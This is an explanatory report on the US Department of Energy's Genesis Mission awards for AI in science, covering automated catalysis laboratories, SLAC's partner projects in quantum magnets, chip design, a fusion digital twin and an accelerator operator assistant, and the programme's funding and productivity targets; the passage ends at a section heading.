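| Type of catalyst | Dissolved rhodium with a ligand | Solid alloy particles on alumina |
| Tests | 680 | 1,493 after ageing |
| Goals | Activity, choice of product, ability to switch | Removal of four gases after ageing |
| Work for people | Choosing ligands and goals, supplying chemicals | The same kind of choices, plus probably filtering, drying and loading |
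| General findings | Trends among 16 ligands | A link between isopentane and nitric oxide, and a hypothesis about copper and platinum |

Neither group has given a cost per experiment, but it can be roughly estimated. *Accelerating catalytic advancements through the precision of high-throughput experiments & calculations* (Vitillo, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a fully automated system at more than $200,000. Dividing $200,000 by the number of tests gives about $290 for each of Flex-Cat's experiments and $130 for each exhaust catalyst. If a laboratory ran such a system for five years at 75 tests a week, the equipment would cost about $10 per test, and one technician at $100,000 a year would add about $26. These figures leave out chemicals, repairs and the cost of developing the system, but they suggest that the cost per test depends more on how heavily the equipment is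 used than on its price.

This is a disadvantage for a short project, because a team that builds a new system for a few hundred tests saves little on the cost of each one. That is another reason for Sokaras's team to use existing equipment.

### Why solid catalysts are harder to automate

Orouji and colleagues name three obstacles to self-driving laboratories for catalysis: a lack of data, the difficulty of connecting calculations with experiments, and the need for platforms that can scale up. All three are more serious for solid catalysts than for dissolved ones. Milad Abolhasani, who leads the NC State group, and two of his co-authors on the review also worked on Flex-Cat.

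The first data problem is knowing what is in the reactor. A chemist can buy or make a pure ligand with a known structure, but Vitillo and colleagues explain that for some solid catalysts, researchers know how they prepared the material but not its microscopic structure. When Mukoyoshi and colleagues made an alloy with indium and tin, some of the indium and tin ended up as oxides on the particles' surface. In the exhaust study, the software learned from the metals and conditions in each recipe, and the article describes microscope images of only four catalysts. As with the A-Lab's powders, the product may differ from what the recipe suggests.

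Sharing data between laboratories is difficult too. In the SLAC-led comparison that UC Santa Barbara described, the four laboratories got different amounts of carbon monoxide and methane, and one of the main causes was how hard they shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after the teams standardised their methods. Vitillo and colleagues estimate that catalysis researchers share only about one data set for every hundred articles. Honda owns the additional raw data from the exhaust study and makes it available on request.

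Connecting experiments with calculations requires measurements that show what happens on the surface. Vitillo and colleagues consider these measurements the main bottleneck, because methods for detecting the key intermediates are still too slow for large searches. Without such measurements, a theorist has to guess which surface to model, and a wrong guess affects every calculated barrier.

Orouji and colleagues want people to stay involved, and a search described by Vitillo and colleagues shows why. The goal was to find catalysts that join propylene molecules in pairs, using copper on porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks. Bayesian optimisation ran for more than six months and 721 experiments, but yields stayed below 5%. The researchers then reconsidered the limits they had set for the search and raised the hydrogen content of the gas to 40%. Yields improved significantly, and microscopy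 and DFT calculations linked the improvement to larger copper particles. The algorithm could not have found this improvement by itself because it only searched within the original limits.

Robots can take over more of the physical work. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2025) present what they call a fully automated system for solid catalysts in *Fully automated and high-fidelity robotic platform enabling accelerated discovery of nanocatalysts*. Scaling up is a separate problem, because heat and gas flow differently through a large reactor than through 100 milligrams of powder. According to Vitillo and colleagues, few groups systematically follow up their small-scale results even in a larger laboratory reactor.

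NC State is now moving from dissolved to solid catalysts. ARPA-E (2026), DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, selected the university for $2,992,500 in funding to develop a self-driving laboratory for solid catalysts that turn biomass and liquid waste into hydrogen-rich gas. The amount is four to six times that of a Genesis Mission Phase I award.

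## The eight other projects in which SLAC is a partner

On the day DOE announced the catalysis award, SLAC also became a partner in eight new projects led by other laboratories, universities and companies. They include multi-year collaborations in quantum materials, microelectronics, biosciences and fusion energy. SLAC had joined ten Phase I projects as a partner in July, in fields such as cosmology and biotechnology. Including the two projects it leads, on catalysis and battery waste, the laboratory is part of 20 awards from the two rounds.

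At least four of the eight projects are probably Phase II awards, because SLAC names four fields for the multi-year projects, which must be Phase II. At least three must be Phase II, because DOE announced only five Phase I awards in October besides SLAC's own.

### Matching SLAC to DOE's list

The Department of Energy's summaries of the Phase II awards include each project's leader and aim but not its partners. SLAC's earlier partnerships and the fields it lists suggest several of the eight projects, some more clearly than others.

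| Project and leader | Aim | Phase | Is SLAC a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT-Core (Berkeley Lab) | Run and design particle accelerators with AI | II | Very likely: SLAC belonged to the earlier stage |
| AXESS (Fermilab) | Design chips for extreme conditions | II | Very likely: SLAC was already working on it in June |
| Digital twin of SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Simulate and optimise the running of a fusion device | II | Likely: SLAC lists fusion and has worked on similar devices |
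| RNA structures (UC San Diego) | Expand the database of RNA structures fivefold | II | Possible: SLAC lists biosciences |
| Enzyme design (University of Washington) | Predict and design working enzymes | II | Possible: SLAC lists biosciences |
| AXIS (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign) | Design better ways to extract rare-earth elements | II | Possible: SLAC works on critical minerals |
| Quantum materials (leader uncertain) | Uncertain | Probably II | Yes, but it is unclear which award this is |

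The "likely" entries are unconfirmed, because even a partner in an earlier stage could have left before the new award. If SLAC belongs to all seven projects, the table is missing one. If it belongs to only one of the bioscience projects and not to AXIS, the table is missing three, some of which could be small Phase I projects. Three other Phase II awards have no close link to SLAC's earlier Genesis Mission work. MIT leads one on particle physics calculations, UC Irvine one on geothermal reservoirs, and Harvard one on quantum error correction.

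Both bioscience projects would suit SLAC. RNA molecules fold into shapes that affect what they do in a cell, and AI models learn to predict those shapes from known examples. The San Diego team wants more examples so that researchers can engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. The Washington project concerns "sequence-structure ensemble modeling", which treats an enzyme as a set of shapes instead of a single one. If one shape has an energy 6 kilojoules per mole above another, about 8% of the molecules will be in it at room temperature. A model that predicts only the most common shape would leave out the higher-energy one, which may be the shape that carries out the reaction.

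SLAC's X-ray facilities can help to measure such shapes. DOE Office of Science's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists SLAC as a collaborator in a different enzyme project, led by James Fraser of UC San Francisco. That project also uses the movements of enzymes to design new ones. It shows what SLAC could contribute, though it is not one of the eight because its award came before October.

### Quantum materials: magnets a few atoms thick

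The quantum materials project may continue MAIQMag (Multimodal AI for 2D Quantum Magnets), one of the collaborations that *SLAC's premier facilities and record-setting datasets fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (Anderson, 2026) described in June. It could also be a quantum information science award that Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, announced on 8 October (Fermilab, 2026). Fermilab tagged that announcement with the initials of its Superconducting Quantum Materials and Systems Center. The two projects would address different scientific problems.

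In a magnetic crystal, the unpaired electrons on each atom act like a tiny compass needle, which physicists call a spin. Neighbouring spins influence one another and may line up or point in alternating directions. In a two-dimensional quantum magnet, the crystal is only one or a few atoms thick, and quantum mechanics links the spins so closely that physicists cannot treat them separately.

Describing N of the simplest spins exactly takes 2ᴺ numbers. At 16 bytes per number, 30 spins need 17 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. Fifty spins need 18 petabytes, a million times as much. A flake of crystal a thousandth of a millimetre across contains millions of spins, so physicists have to simplify.

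One common simplification gives each pair of neighbours an energy that depends on whether their spins agree. Take a square grid in which spins prefer to oppose both their nearest neighbours (strength J₁) and their diagonal neighbours (strength J₂). They cannot do both. Two patterns compete, with these energies per spin:

- checkerboard: −2J₁ + 2J₂
- stripes: −2J₂

The crystal adopts the pattern with the lower energy, which is the checkerboard if J₂ is less than half of J₁. If J₁ is 10 millielectronvolts (meV, thousandths of an electronvolt), the crystal forms a checkerboard with J₂ at 4.8 meV and stripes with J₂ at 5.2 meV. An error of 0.4 meV in the calculation can therefore predict the wrong pattern, whereas in the catalyst examples a gap of 60 meV was enough to determine the main product. DFT errors cancel better here because both patterns occur in the same crystal, but an accuracy of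 0.4 meV is still hard to achieve. When J₂ is close to half of J₁, quantum effects can prevent either pattern from forming.

According to Anderson, existing databases and models do not fully capture these magnetic structures. The MAIQMag team, which includes SLAC researchers, is building a database of two-dimensional quantum magnets and will use it to train or adapt AI models. Researchers usually train such a model on detailed calculations of how the energy of known crystals depends on atomic positions and spin directions. The model can then estimate the energies of many magnetic patterns in a new crystal, and the researchers run the full calculation only for the most promising ones.

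The AI model could save a lot of computing time. Suppose a crystal's repeating unit has eight magnetic atoms, each pointing up or down. Reversing every spin doesn't change the energy, so there are 128 distinct patterns to compare. At ten hours each, the full calculations take 1,280 hours. If the AI model picks out the best five, the full calculations take only 50 hours. But a model trained on DFT results also learns DFT's errors, so it may quickly settle on the wrong pattern. Experiments can reveal such mistakes, and SLAC's most natural contribution would be X-ray measurements of real magnets.

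The project aims to shorten such modelling "significantly". Matthias Kling, a professor of photon science at SLAC, expects a platform that answers questions "in real time". Anderson gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

If SLAC's partner is instead Fermilab's centre, the project probably concerns superconducting circuits for quantum computers. These circuits lose their stored energy to flaws in the material, such as thin layers of oxide on the metal. The time they keep it is

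T = Q/(2πf),

where f is the circuit's frequency and Q, the quality factor, is a measure of how little energy it loses in each cycle. At 5 gigahertz, a Q of 10 million gives about 0.3 milliseconds. Doubling Q would double the time available for a computation. Software could search for surface treatments that raise Q, and X-rays could identify the oxide that each treatment leaves behind. That would resemble the catalysis project quite closely, since both would try to connect a surface's structure with its performance.

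### AXESS: chips for cold, radiation and speed

AXESS, a Fermilab-led project, is meant to speed up the design of special chips for scientific instruments. SLAC needs such chips for its own instruments. At LCLS's full speed, each pulse produces up to 40 megabytes of data, and the next pulse arrives a microsecond later. Storing everything is impractical, so chips close to the detector have to select which data to keep. Other experiments need electronics that work near absolute zero or under intense radiation.

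Ordinary design software relies on models of how each transistor behaves, which manufacturers typically measure between about −40 and 125 °C. Far below that range the models fail. One important property is the voltage that changes a transistor's leakage current tenfold. In an ideal transistor it is

S = (k_BT/q) ln 10,

where q is the charge of an electron. The formula gives 60 millivolts at room temperature and 15 millivolts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At 4 kelvin it gives only 0.8 millivolts, but imperfections keep real transistors at roughly ten times that or more. An engineer who trusted the formula would misjudge both the leakage and the voltage needed to switch the transistor on.

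Radiation causes a different problem, because a single particle can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1. A standard remedy is to store three copies of the bit and take a majority vote. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of flipping before the circuit next corrects it, the vote is wrong only about three times in 100 million. This takes more than three times as much circuitry, which uses more power and produces more heat, a serious problem in a cold instrument.

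A chip design therefore involves many compromises, and AXESS is meant to apply AI to the whole process. Ryan Herbst, SLAC's chief engineer, told Anderson that SLAC and its partners are building general AI models, agent-based design tools and curated data sets. An agent might start from an engineer's specification, such as a speed, a power limit and a temperature. It would propose a circuit, run it in a simulator, check which requirements the circuit missed and revise the design. Once a version passed, other programs would turn it into a physical layout and check it against the manufacturer's rules. Engineers would then send the layout to a factory and measure the finished chip, and they could use the measurements to correct the transistor models for the next design.

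The last step is essential because a search inside a simulator tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 designs that are all equally fast, and the simulator's random error is 5%. The design that appears fastest will seem about 16% faster than it really is. A catalyst search that relies on noisy measurements has a similar problem, but a chemist can repeat the test the next day, while a new chip takes months to make.

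Manufacturing time also limits the benefit of faster design. Suppose a chip takes three months to design, four to manufacture and two to test. A three-year project has time for four such cycles. If AI made design six times as fast, cutting it to two weeks, each cycle would take six and a half months, and the project would have time for only one more chip. The benefit would be larger if better simulations also reduced the number of chips that fail.

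DOE says the aim is to "rapidly" design rugged chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Neither DOE's summary nor Herbst's description includes a result from the earlier stage or a figure for the expected speed-up.

### The digital twin of SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building SPARC to show that a fairly small device can produce more power from fusion than it puts into heating the fuel. SPARC is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. The magnets are superconducting and designed to produce a field of about 12 tesla. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power.

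The plasma can become unstable and collapse within milliseconds, dumping its energy on the walls. Operators want to plan each pulse to avoid this, but detailed simulations of a plasma can take days on a supercomputer. The DOE award will pay for a digital twin, a computer model of one machine that researchers keep updating with measurements from that machine.

An AI model trained on the slow simulations can approximate their results in a fraction of a second. Operators could then try thousands of combinations of magnet currents and heating power before a pulse and choose one that performs well without coming close to an instability. After the pulse, they would compare the prediction with the measurements and adjust the model.

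A simple way to combine the two is to weight each by its precision:

new estimate = prediction + K (measurement − prediction), with K = σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_m²),

where σ_p and σ_m are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the model predicts a temperature of 120 million °C, give or take 20 million, and an instrument measures 100 million, give or take 10 million. K is then 0.8, and the combined estimate is 104 million, give or take 9 million. If the model is overconfident and claims an uncertainty of 5 million, K falls to 0.2 and the estimate barely moves from the prediction, to 116 million. A twin with poor uncertainty estimates can thus ignore evidence that it is wrong.

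This is a particular concern for SPARC because it has not yet run. The first version of the twin must rely on simulations and data from other tokamaks, most of which use much weaker magnetic fields. Its predictions will be least reliable in the first months of operation, when the operators will also have the least experience.

Anderson reports that a team including SLAC researchers recently showed how AI models can predict that a tokamak is becoming unstable, so that an automatic controller can steer the plasma back. Ryan Coffee, a senior scientist at SLAC, stresses the speed of such decisions. Some instabilities grow exponentially, so even a short delay can greatly increase the correction needed. For example, if the plasma has drifted by 1 millimetre and the drift multiplies by 2.7 every five milliseconds, a controller that responds after one millisecond has to correct 1.2 millimetres. After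 ten milliseconds the drift is 7.4 millimetres, and after 20 it is 55, which may be too much for the magnets to reverse.

Accuracy matters as well as speed. If ten of 100 pulses would become unstable, a program that catches nine of them but also gives false alarms in a tenth of the stable pulses would issue 18 warnings, half of them false. Operators would probably accept that if a false alarm meant losing only one pulse and a missed instability could damage the machine. They would object if the program shut down the plasma each time instead of making a small correction.

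If SLAC is a partner in the SPARC project, its most likely contribution is fast prediction, possibly on chips built into the control system. DOE says the twin is meant to simulate and optimise SPARC's operation. This may not include controlling the plasma during a pulse, which is harder and riskier.

### MOAT-Core: from a request to a magnet setting

The most mature of the four is MOAT-Core (Multi-Office Accelerator Team Core), which Jean-Luc Vay of Berkeley Lab leads. Its prototype included six companies and seven national laboratories, including SLAC, according to Berkeley Lab. Berkeley Lab's *Harnessing AI for Particle Accelerator Innovation* also names SLAC. The new award expands the project to 16 institutions.

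The prototype's main product is Osprey, an AI assistant for accelerator operators. Berkeley Lab first used it at its synchrotron, the Advanced Light Source. According to the lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*, operators can use ordinary language to set up experiments, adjust the beam, find faults and record data.

A synchrotron serves dozens of beamlines at once, so a beam adjustment that helps one group can spoil another group's measurement. Suppose an operator asks a software assistant to raise the beam by 0.1 millimetres at one beamline and leave it where it is at the next. Procedures differ between facilities, but the assistant could handle the request as follows.

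1. Find the devices. A language model works out which steering magnets and position monitors the operator means. This is harder than it sounds, since a control system can have tens of thousands of channels with abbreviated names.
2. Measure the response. An ordinary program changes each magnet's current slightly and records how far the beam moves.
3. Calculate the settings. The program finds the currents that produce the requested movement.
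4. Check the plan. Software compares the new currents with fixed limits, and the operator approves or rejects them.
5. Apply the change in small steps. After each step, the program reads the monitors and restores the old settings if the beam has not moved as expected.
6. Record what happened in the logbook.

The third step is simple algebra. Say one ampere in magnet A moves the beam by 0.5 millimetres at the first beamline and 0.1 at the second, while one ampere in magnet B moves it by 0.2 and 0.4. The changes in current, a and b, must satisfy

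0.5a + 0.2b = 0.1
0.1a + 0.4b = 0.

The solution is a = 0.22 and b = −0.056 amperes. Magnet A carries most of the current, and magnet B cancels magnet A's effect at the second beamline.

Each check catches different mistakes. If the software has the wrong sign for both currents, they are still small enough to pass the limits in step 4. But if step 5 divides the change into four parts, the first part moves the beam down by 0.025 millimetres instead of up, and the program stops. A misunderstanding in step 1 is more dangerous. If the language model picks the wrong beamline, the program will calculate correct currents for that beamline, the currents will stay within the limits, and the measured movement will match the plan. Only a person who knows what the request meant is likely to notice the mistake.

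Accelerators also have interlocks, which switch off the beam if it strays too far or if radiation appears where it should not. These work independently of the assistant, so they protect people and equipment even when every earlier check fails. They do not trip when a setting is safe but wrong for the experiment.

The effectiveness of human approval depends on how carefully operators check each request. If the assistant picks the wrong device in 1% of requests and operators catch nine out of ten of these mistakes, one request in 1,000 goes wrong. At 50 requests a day, that is one every 20 days. If the assistant improves and errs in only 0.2% of requests, but operators come to trust it and catch only half of the mistakes, the rate is still one in 1,000.

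The best evidence for Osprey so far is that it could be adapted to different facilities. Thorsten Hellert, a scientist at the Advanced Light Source, says, "You can plug Osprey into a new facility and it works." That is impressive because accelerators are custom-built and laboratories rarely share software for them. However, Hellert works on the tool, and an outside test should measure how often it picks the wrong device and how much time it saves an experienced operator.

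With the new award, the team will bring Osprey to more accelerators, connect it to digital twins and use it for design, which Berkeley Lab describes as an expansion beyond day-to-day operation. A twin could add another check before step 5 by predicting how new settings would affect the whole machine. According to Anderson, SLAC's part is to make such twins easier to build and to help develop agents that work with logbooks, schedules, technical reports and control programs. Auralee Edelen, a lead scientist at SLAC, speaks for this work. SLAC's machine learning tools for tuning beams are already used at accelerators around the world.

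Designing a new accelerator currently takes years of computation and testing. Engineers choose the type, strength, length and position of every magnet. Twenty magnets with ten possible strengths each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that simulated a million of them per second would take about three million years to try them all. Software has to learn from each simulation which designs are likely to be good, much as Bayesian optimisation does with catalysts. Data from existing machines would make the simulations more accurate.

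### How the catalysis award compares

The catalysis project is much smaller than the Phase II projects. The Quantum Insider's *DOE Announces $293 Million Genesis Mission Funding* (2026) gives a range of $6 million to $15 million over three years for Phase II. The 12 awards in October average about $13 million, which is 18 to 27 times the size of a Phase I award.

| Project | Award | Earlier work | What the AI controls |
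|---|---|---|---|
| Catalysis | $0.5–0.75 million, about nine months | Probably ISAAC, without published tests | The choice of experiments, to an unspecified degree |
| Quantum materials | $6–15 million, three years, if Phase II | A database under construction, if it continues MAIQMag | Probably nothing directly |
| AXESS | $6–15 million, three years | Design tools under development | Simulations and chip designs |
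| SPARC digital twin | $6–15 million, three years | Predictions for other tokamaks | Plans for pulses, possibly more later |
| MOAT-Core | $6–15 million, three years | An assistant in use at a synchrotron | Beam settings, on an operator's request |

The difference is smaller per partner. If MOAT-Core's 16 institutions shared an average award equally, each would get about $830,000, or $280,000 a year. Four institutions sharing the catalysis award would each get money at an annual rate of $170,000 to $250,000. The main advantage of Phase II is that it gives a team three years, which is enough time to hire people, repair a failed design and repeat an experiment.

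Phase II awards are meant for projects that have already shown promise, but they are only a rough guide to maturity because teams could apply for Phase II without completing a Phase I project. Operators use MOAT-Core's software, whereas the SPARC team will model a machine that has not yet run. The catalysis project may fall somewhere in between, because SLAC presents ISAAC as a working tool.

MOAT-Core is also the closest of the four to what the catalysis team has to build. A request for a new X-ray measurement has to go through similar steps: finding the right instrument, calculating its settings, checking them and recording the result. The two projects could reasonably share software, particularly as Berkeley Lab, Brookhaven and SLAC all took part in the MOAT prototype. The check in step 5 would be harder to reuse, because a program can restore a magnet's old current within seconds but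 cannot restore a catalyst that the X-ray beam has damaged or an electrode whose copper has dissolved. The catalysis team would have to catch more of its mistakes before an experiment starts, or keep spare samples of every important catalyst.

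## The Genesis Mission: money, targets and the dispute over budgets

The SLAC-led catalysis project is part of the Genesis Mission, which grew from an executive order to 297 projects in less than a year. The programme promises to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and much of its money comes from DOE's ordinary research budget. Both the promise and the funding source are open to dispute.

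### From an order to 297 projects

President Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. The programme had no defined budget at that point, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Its goal was to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", according to a DOE press release quoted in Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026).

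DOE made the first awards in December, worth over $320 million according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*. They fund the American Science Cloud, which will host data and AI models for researchers, and the consortium that builds those models. They also fund 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories, and another 37 awards support data and AI models for particular fields. Most of the money went to national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

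In February 2026 DOE published a list of 26 challenges (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Some have numerical targets. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a DOE presentation for applicants, lists targets of making electricity grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and developing materials in months instead of decades. The summary of the autonomous laboratories challenge, which covers the SLAC-led catalysis project, gives no number.

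The Department of Energy (DOE) called for applications on 17 March, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Phase I teams had six weeks to apply, and DOE received more applications than for any earlier call. On 22 July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. On the same day Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs the mission, raised the number of challenges to 33, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

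The October round added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards, including the one for catalysis. The Department of Energy counts 297 projects in the first year. The two rounds total 296, so the department presumably added one project separately.

### What the awards pay and how a team can win more

A Phase I award is $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and a Phase II award is $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy derived the Phase II range from the Phase I range, based on wanting a Phase II team to put in three to five times as much effort per year. The smallest Phase I award equals about $667,000 a year, and three times that over three years is $6 million. The largest equals $1 million a year, and five times that over three years is $15 million.

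To win a larger Phase II award, a Phase I team must first show with numbers that its use of AI is "on a trajectory to yield a transformative scientific capability". The Department of Energy (DOE) makes a go/no-go decision after six months, or after nine if the team asks for an extension. A team that passes may compete for Phase II but isn't guaranteed an award. According to DOE, a Phase II project may merge several Phase I teams, drop members, bring in outside researchers and take on additional topics. Sokaras's team could, for example, merge with a group that has better robots.

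The Phase II deadline of 17 December 2026 is less than five months after the July announcement, so even the earliest teams would apply before their six-month decision, unless DOE moves the date. Teams that miss it may have another chance, because DOE plans a second competition for both phases in fiscal year 2027, according to *The Genesis Mission*, the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary of the call.

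### How much of the money DOE already has

The call had $293.76 million available from current and earlier budgets. The projects selected so far will probably cost more than that. The next table assumes that every July project except the nuclear one is a Phase I project, and that DOE pays for three-year projects in equal yearly installments.

| Projects | Full cost ($ million) | First year only ($ million) |
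|---|---|---|
| 277 Phase I projects from July | 139–208 | 139–208 |
| Nuclear energy project | 60 | 20 |
| 12 Phase II projects from October | 159 | 53 |
| Six Phase I projects from October | 3–4.5 | 3–4.5 |
| Total | 361–431 | 215–285 |

The available money covers the first year but not the full cost. On these assumptions, Congress still has to provide about $146 million for the three-year projects, and DOE warned applicants that funding for later years depends on future appropriations. The catalysis project faces less risk because DOE can fund a nine-month award entirely from money it already has, but a Phase II award would depend on new money.

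### What doubling productivity would mean

A quantity that doubles in ten years grows by

2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2% a year.

After five years of such growth, productivity would be 41% higher. But productivity is output divided by input, and DOE has not defined either consistently. The original goal refers to American science and engineering as a whole. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil talks about the productivity and impact of research spending, which suggests results per dollar.

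Gil has also named more concrete goals: quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. These are easier to check, but none of them measures productivity. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that he also lists the creation of frontier AI models designed for science as an outcome. That would not measure productivity either, because DOE would still have to find out whether scientists discover more with the models.

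*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that research productivity in the United States had fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, because it takes more and more researchers to keep the economy growing at the same rate. If that decline continues, AI would have to raise productivity by about 13% a year, or more than threefold over ten years, to achieve a net gain of 7.2% a year.

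A measure based on dollars could also improve because of a budget cut, even if research itself did not improve. Suppose Congress cuts a research budget by 13% and the number of papers stays the same for a while, since most of them report work that earlier grants paid for. Papers per dollar would rise by 15%, equal to two years' progress towards the goal.

A more convincing test would compare similar teams. DOE's reviewers must have rejected many proposals that were almost as good as the weakest ones they accepted. An evaluator could follow the teams on both sides of the cutoff for several years and count confirmed results, such as catalysts that a second laboratory has reproduced. This would measure the effect of the award as a whole. To isolate the effect of AI, some teams would need the same money without the AI tools.

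### What research shows about AI and scientific output

For a few months, one study seemed to provide almost exactly this evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a company that had supposedly given an AI tool to randomly chosen teams at different times in a materials laboratory with 1,018 scientists. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. A 44% gain equals about five years of growth at 7.2% a year.

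In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the research itself, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The result is therefore not evidence for or against AI in materials research. These problems are also a reason to be wary of older articles and policy papers that still cite the 44% figure.

Studies of published papers use firmer data but address a narrower question. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. However, AI use was associated with a decrease of about 5% in the range of topics that scientists studied. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the extra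 papers, because productive scientists with large groups may be more likely to adopt new tools.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' output before and after they apparently began to write with language models. Their preprint output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background. Complex, polished writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it became a sign of a weaker one. If DOE measured productivity by counting papers, it could report a doubling that came largely from faster writing.

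Both studies cover tools older than those available in late 2026, so they may underestimate what scientists can do with AI now. The experiments on catalysts give more direct evidence, but only about single tasks. For example, Sheng and colleagues estimated a time saving of about 60% in measuring a reaction rate. This would speed up a whole research project only to the extent that measuring rates had been slowing it down.

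### Targets in related chemistry projects

Several chemistry projects have published figures that are easier to test than a doubling of national productivity.

| Project | Funding | Published aim |
|---|---|---|
| Metals from battery waste, led by SLAC | Genesis Phase I | At least 80% purity within nine months, with a comparison to conventional methods |
| Separation of rare-earth elements, led by UC Santa Barbara | Genesis Phase I | At least twice the selectivity within nine months |
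| Electrochemical refinery, led by Caltech | Genesis, July round | Search more than 10 billion possible combinations of conditions |
| Catalyst foundry, led by Argonne | ARPA-E, $2.77 million | Commercial catalysts in under five years instead of 15 to 20 |
| SYNTH-ON, led by the National Laboratory of the Rockies | ARPA-E, $2.84 million | Develop catalysts ten times as fast |

The battery project has the clearest test. According to *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals* (Anderson, 2026), SLAC and the University of Southern California will run several cycles in which AI agents propose ways to separate cobalt, nickel and manganese, and researchers test them. The comparison with conventional literature searches and recovery methods matters at least as much as the 80% purity target, because a chemist without AI might also reach that target.

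Purity is an incomplete measure, however, because a process could reach 80% by recovering only the easiest tenth of the metal. The team would also need to report how much metal it recovers and how much energy and which chemicals this takes. Battery makers typically need purity above 99%, far higher than 80%.

*Two UCSB-led projects selected for DOE's Genesis Mission* (Masuda, 2026) describes the rare-earth project, which helps to show how far apart these levels are. The team will design a small molecule that binds metal ions and a protein that recognises the resulting pair. Selectivity is how much more strongly the system binds one metal than another. Suppose a solution contains equal amounts of two metals, and the small molecule binds four atoms of the wanted metal for each atom of the other. The product is 80% pure. Doubling the selectivity to eight to one raises the purity to 89%.

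Higher purity requires repeated steps, each multiplying the ratio. For 99.5% purity, the ratio has to reach 199 to 1. This takes four steps if each multiplies the ratio by four (4⁴ = 256), and three if each multiplies it by eight (8³ = 512). A twofold improvement would save one step in four, which is useful but would not transform the industry. It is a sensible nine-month target because the team can measure the result directly and a miss would be clear.

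Caltech's figure of 10 billion combinations describes the size of the problem, and no laboratory could test more than a tiny part of them. An instrument that ran one experiment every ten minutes for nine months without a break would test about 39,000 combinations, or four in every million.

The size of the search is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Ten settings with ten options each give 10 billion combinations. If each setting affected the result independently and there were no measurement error, 91 well-chosen experiments would be enough to estimate all the effects. That is one experiment for a starting point and nine for each setting. The search is hard because the settings interact. The best electrolyte may depend on the gas, and both may depend on the voltage.

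Lila Sciences, a company that works on autonomous laboratories, will train an algorithm on earlier results from Caltech's automated electrode device. In those experiments, metal catalysts with organic coatings turned carbon dioxide into products such as ethylene and ethanol. The algorithm should later choose experiments and send instructions to the instrument. A Berkeley Lab scientist will build digital twins of the electrochemical systems. The existing data cover only carbon dioxide, so the planned move to compounds containing nitrogen and sulphur will show whether what the algorithm has learned applies more generally.

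### ARPA-E: from a faster search to a usable catalyst

ARPA-E's catalyst programme, CATALCHEM-E, is separate from the Genesis Mission awards and funds 12 projects with a total of about $34 million. ARPA-E's *CATALCHEM-E Project Descriptions* lists amounts of $2.5 million to $3 million per project. Most of these projects aim to produce catalysts that industry could use, whereas the aim of Sokaras's project is to find rules.

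SYNTH-ON hopes to make catalyst development ten times as fast. A ten-year programme would take one year if every stage sped up that much, but automated laboratories mostly speed up the early stages. If a company spends three years finding a catalyst and seven on larger batches, durability tests and trials in a plant, making only the search ten times as fast reduces the total from ten years to 7.3.

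Several ARPA-E teams have evidently planned for this. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will test only the most promising candidates under more industrial conditions, and the best ones in engineered electrodes. SYNTH-ON is meant to produce thousands of samples a day and scale up to kilograms. Argonne's project includes pilot-scale testing and has Johnson Matthey, a large catalyst manufacturer, as a partner. SLAC is another partner, according to Chemical Online's *Argonne To Lead $2.8M Project To Accelerate Catalyst Discovery* (2026).

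Argonne's target of under five years is therefore more informative than a target for faster searching, because it covers the whole path to a commercial product. But nobody will know for years whether the project has met it. Until then, ARPA-E will have to rely on intermediate signs, such as how many candidates from small tests also work at pilot scale. Argonne will also build a shared library of catalyst data from experiments, calculations and publications. That could help other teams, including the SLAC-led one if it gets access, sooner than a new catalyst would.

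### Did DOE divert research money to Genesis?

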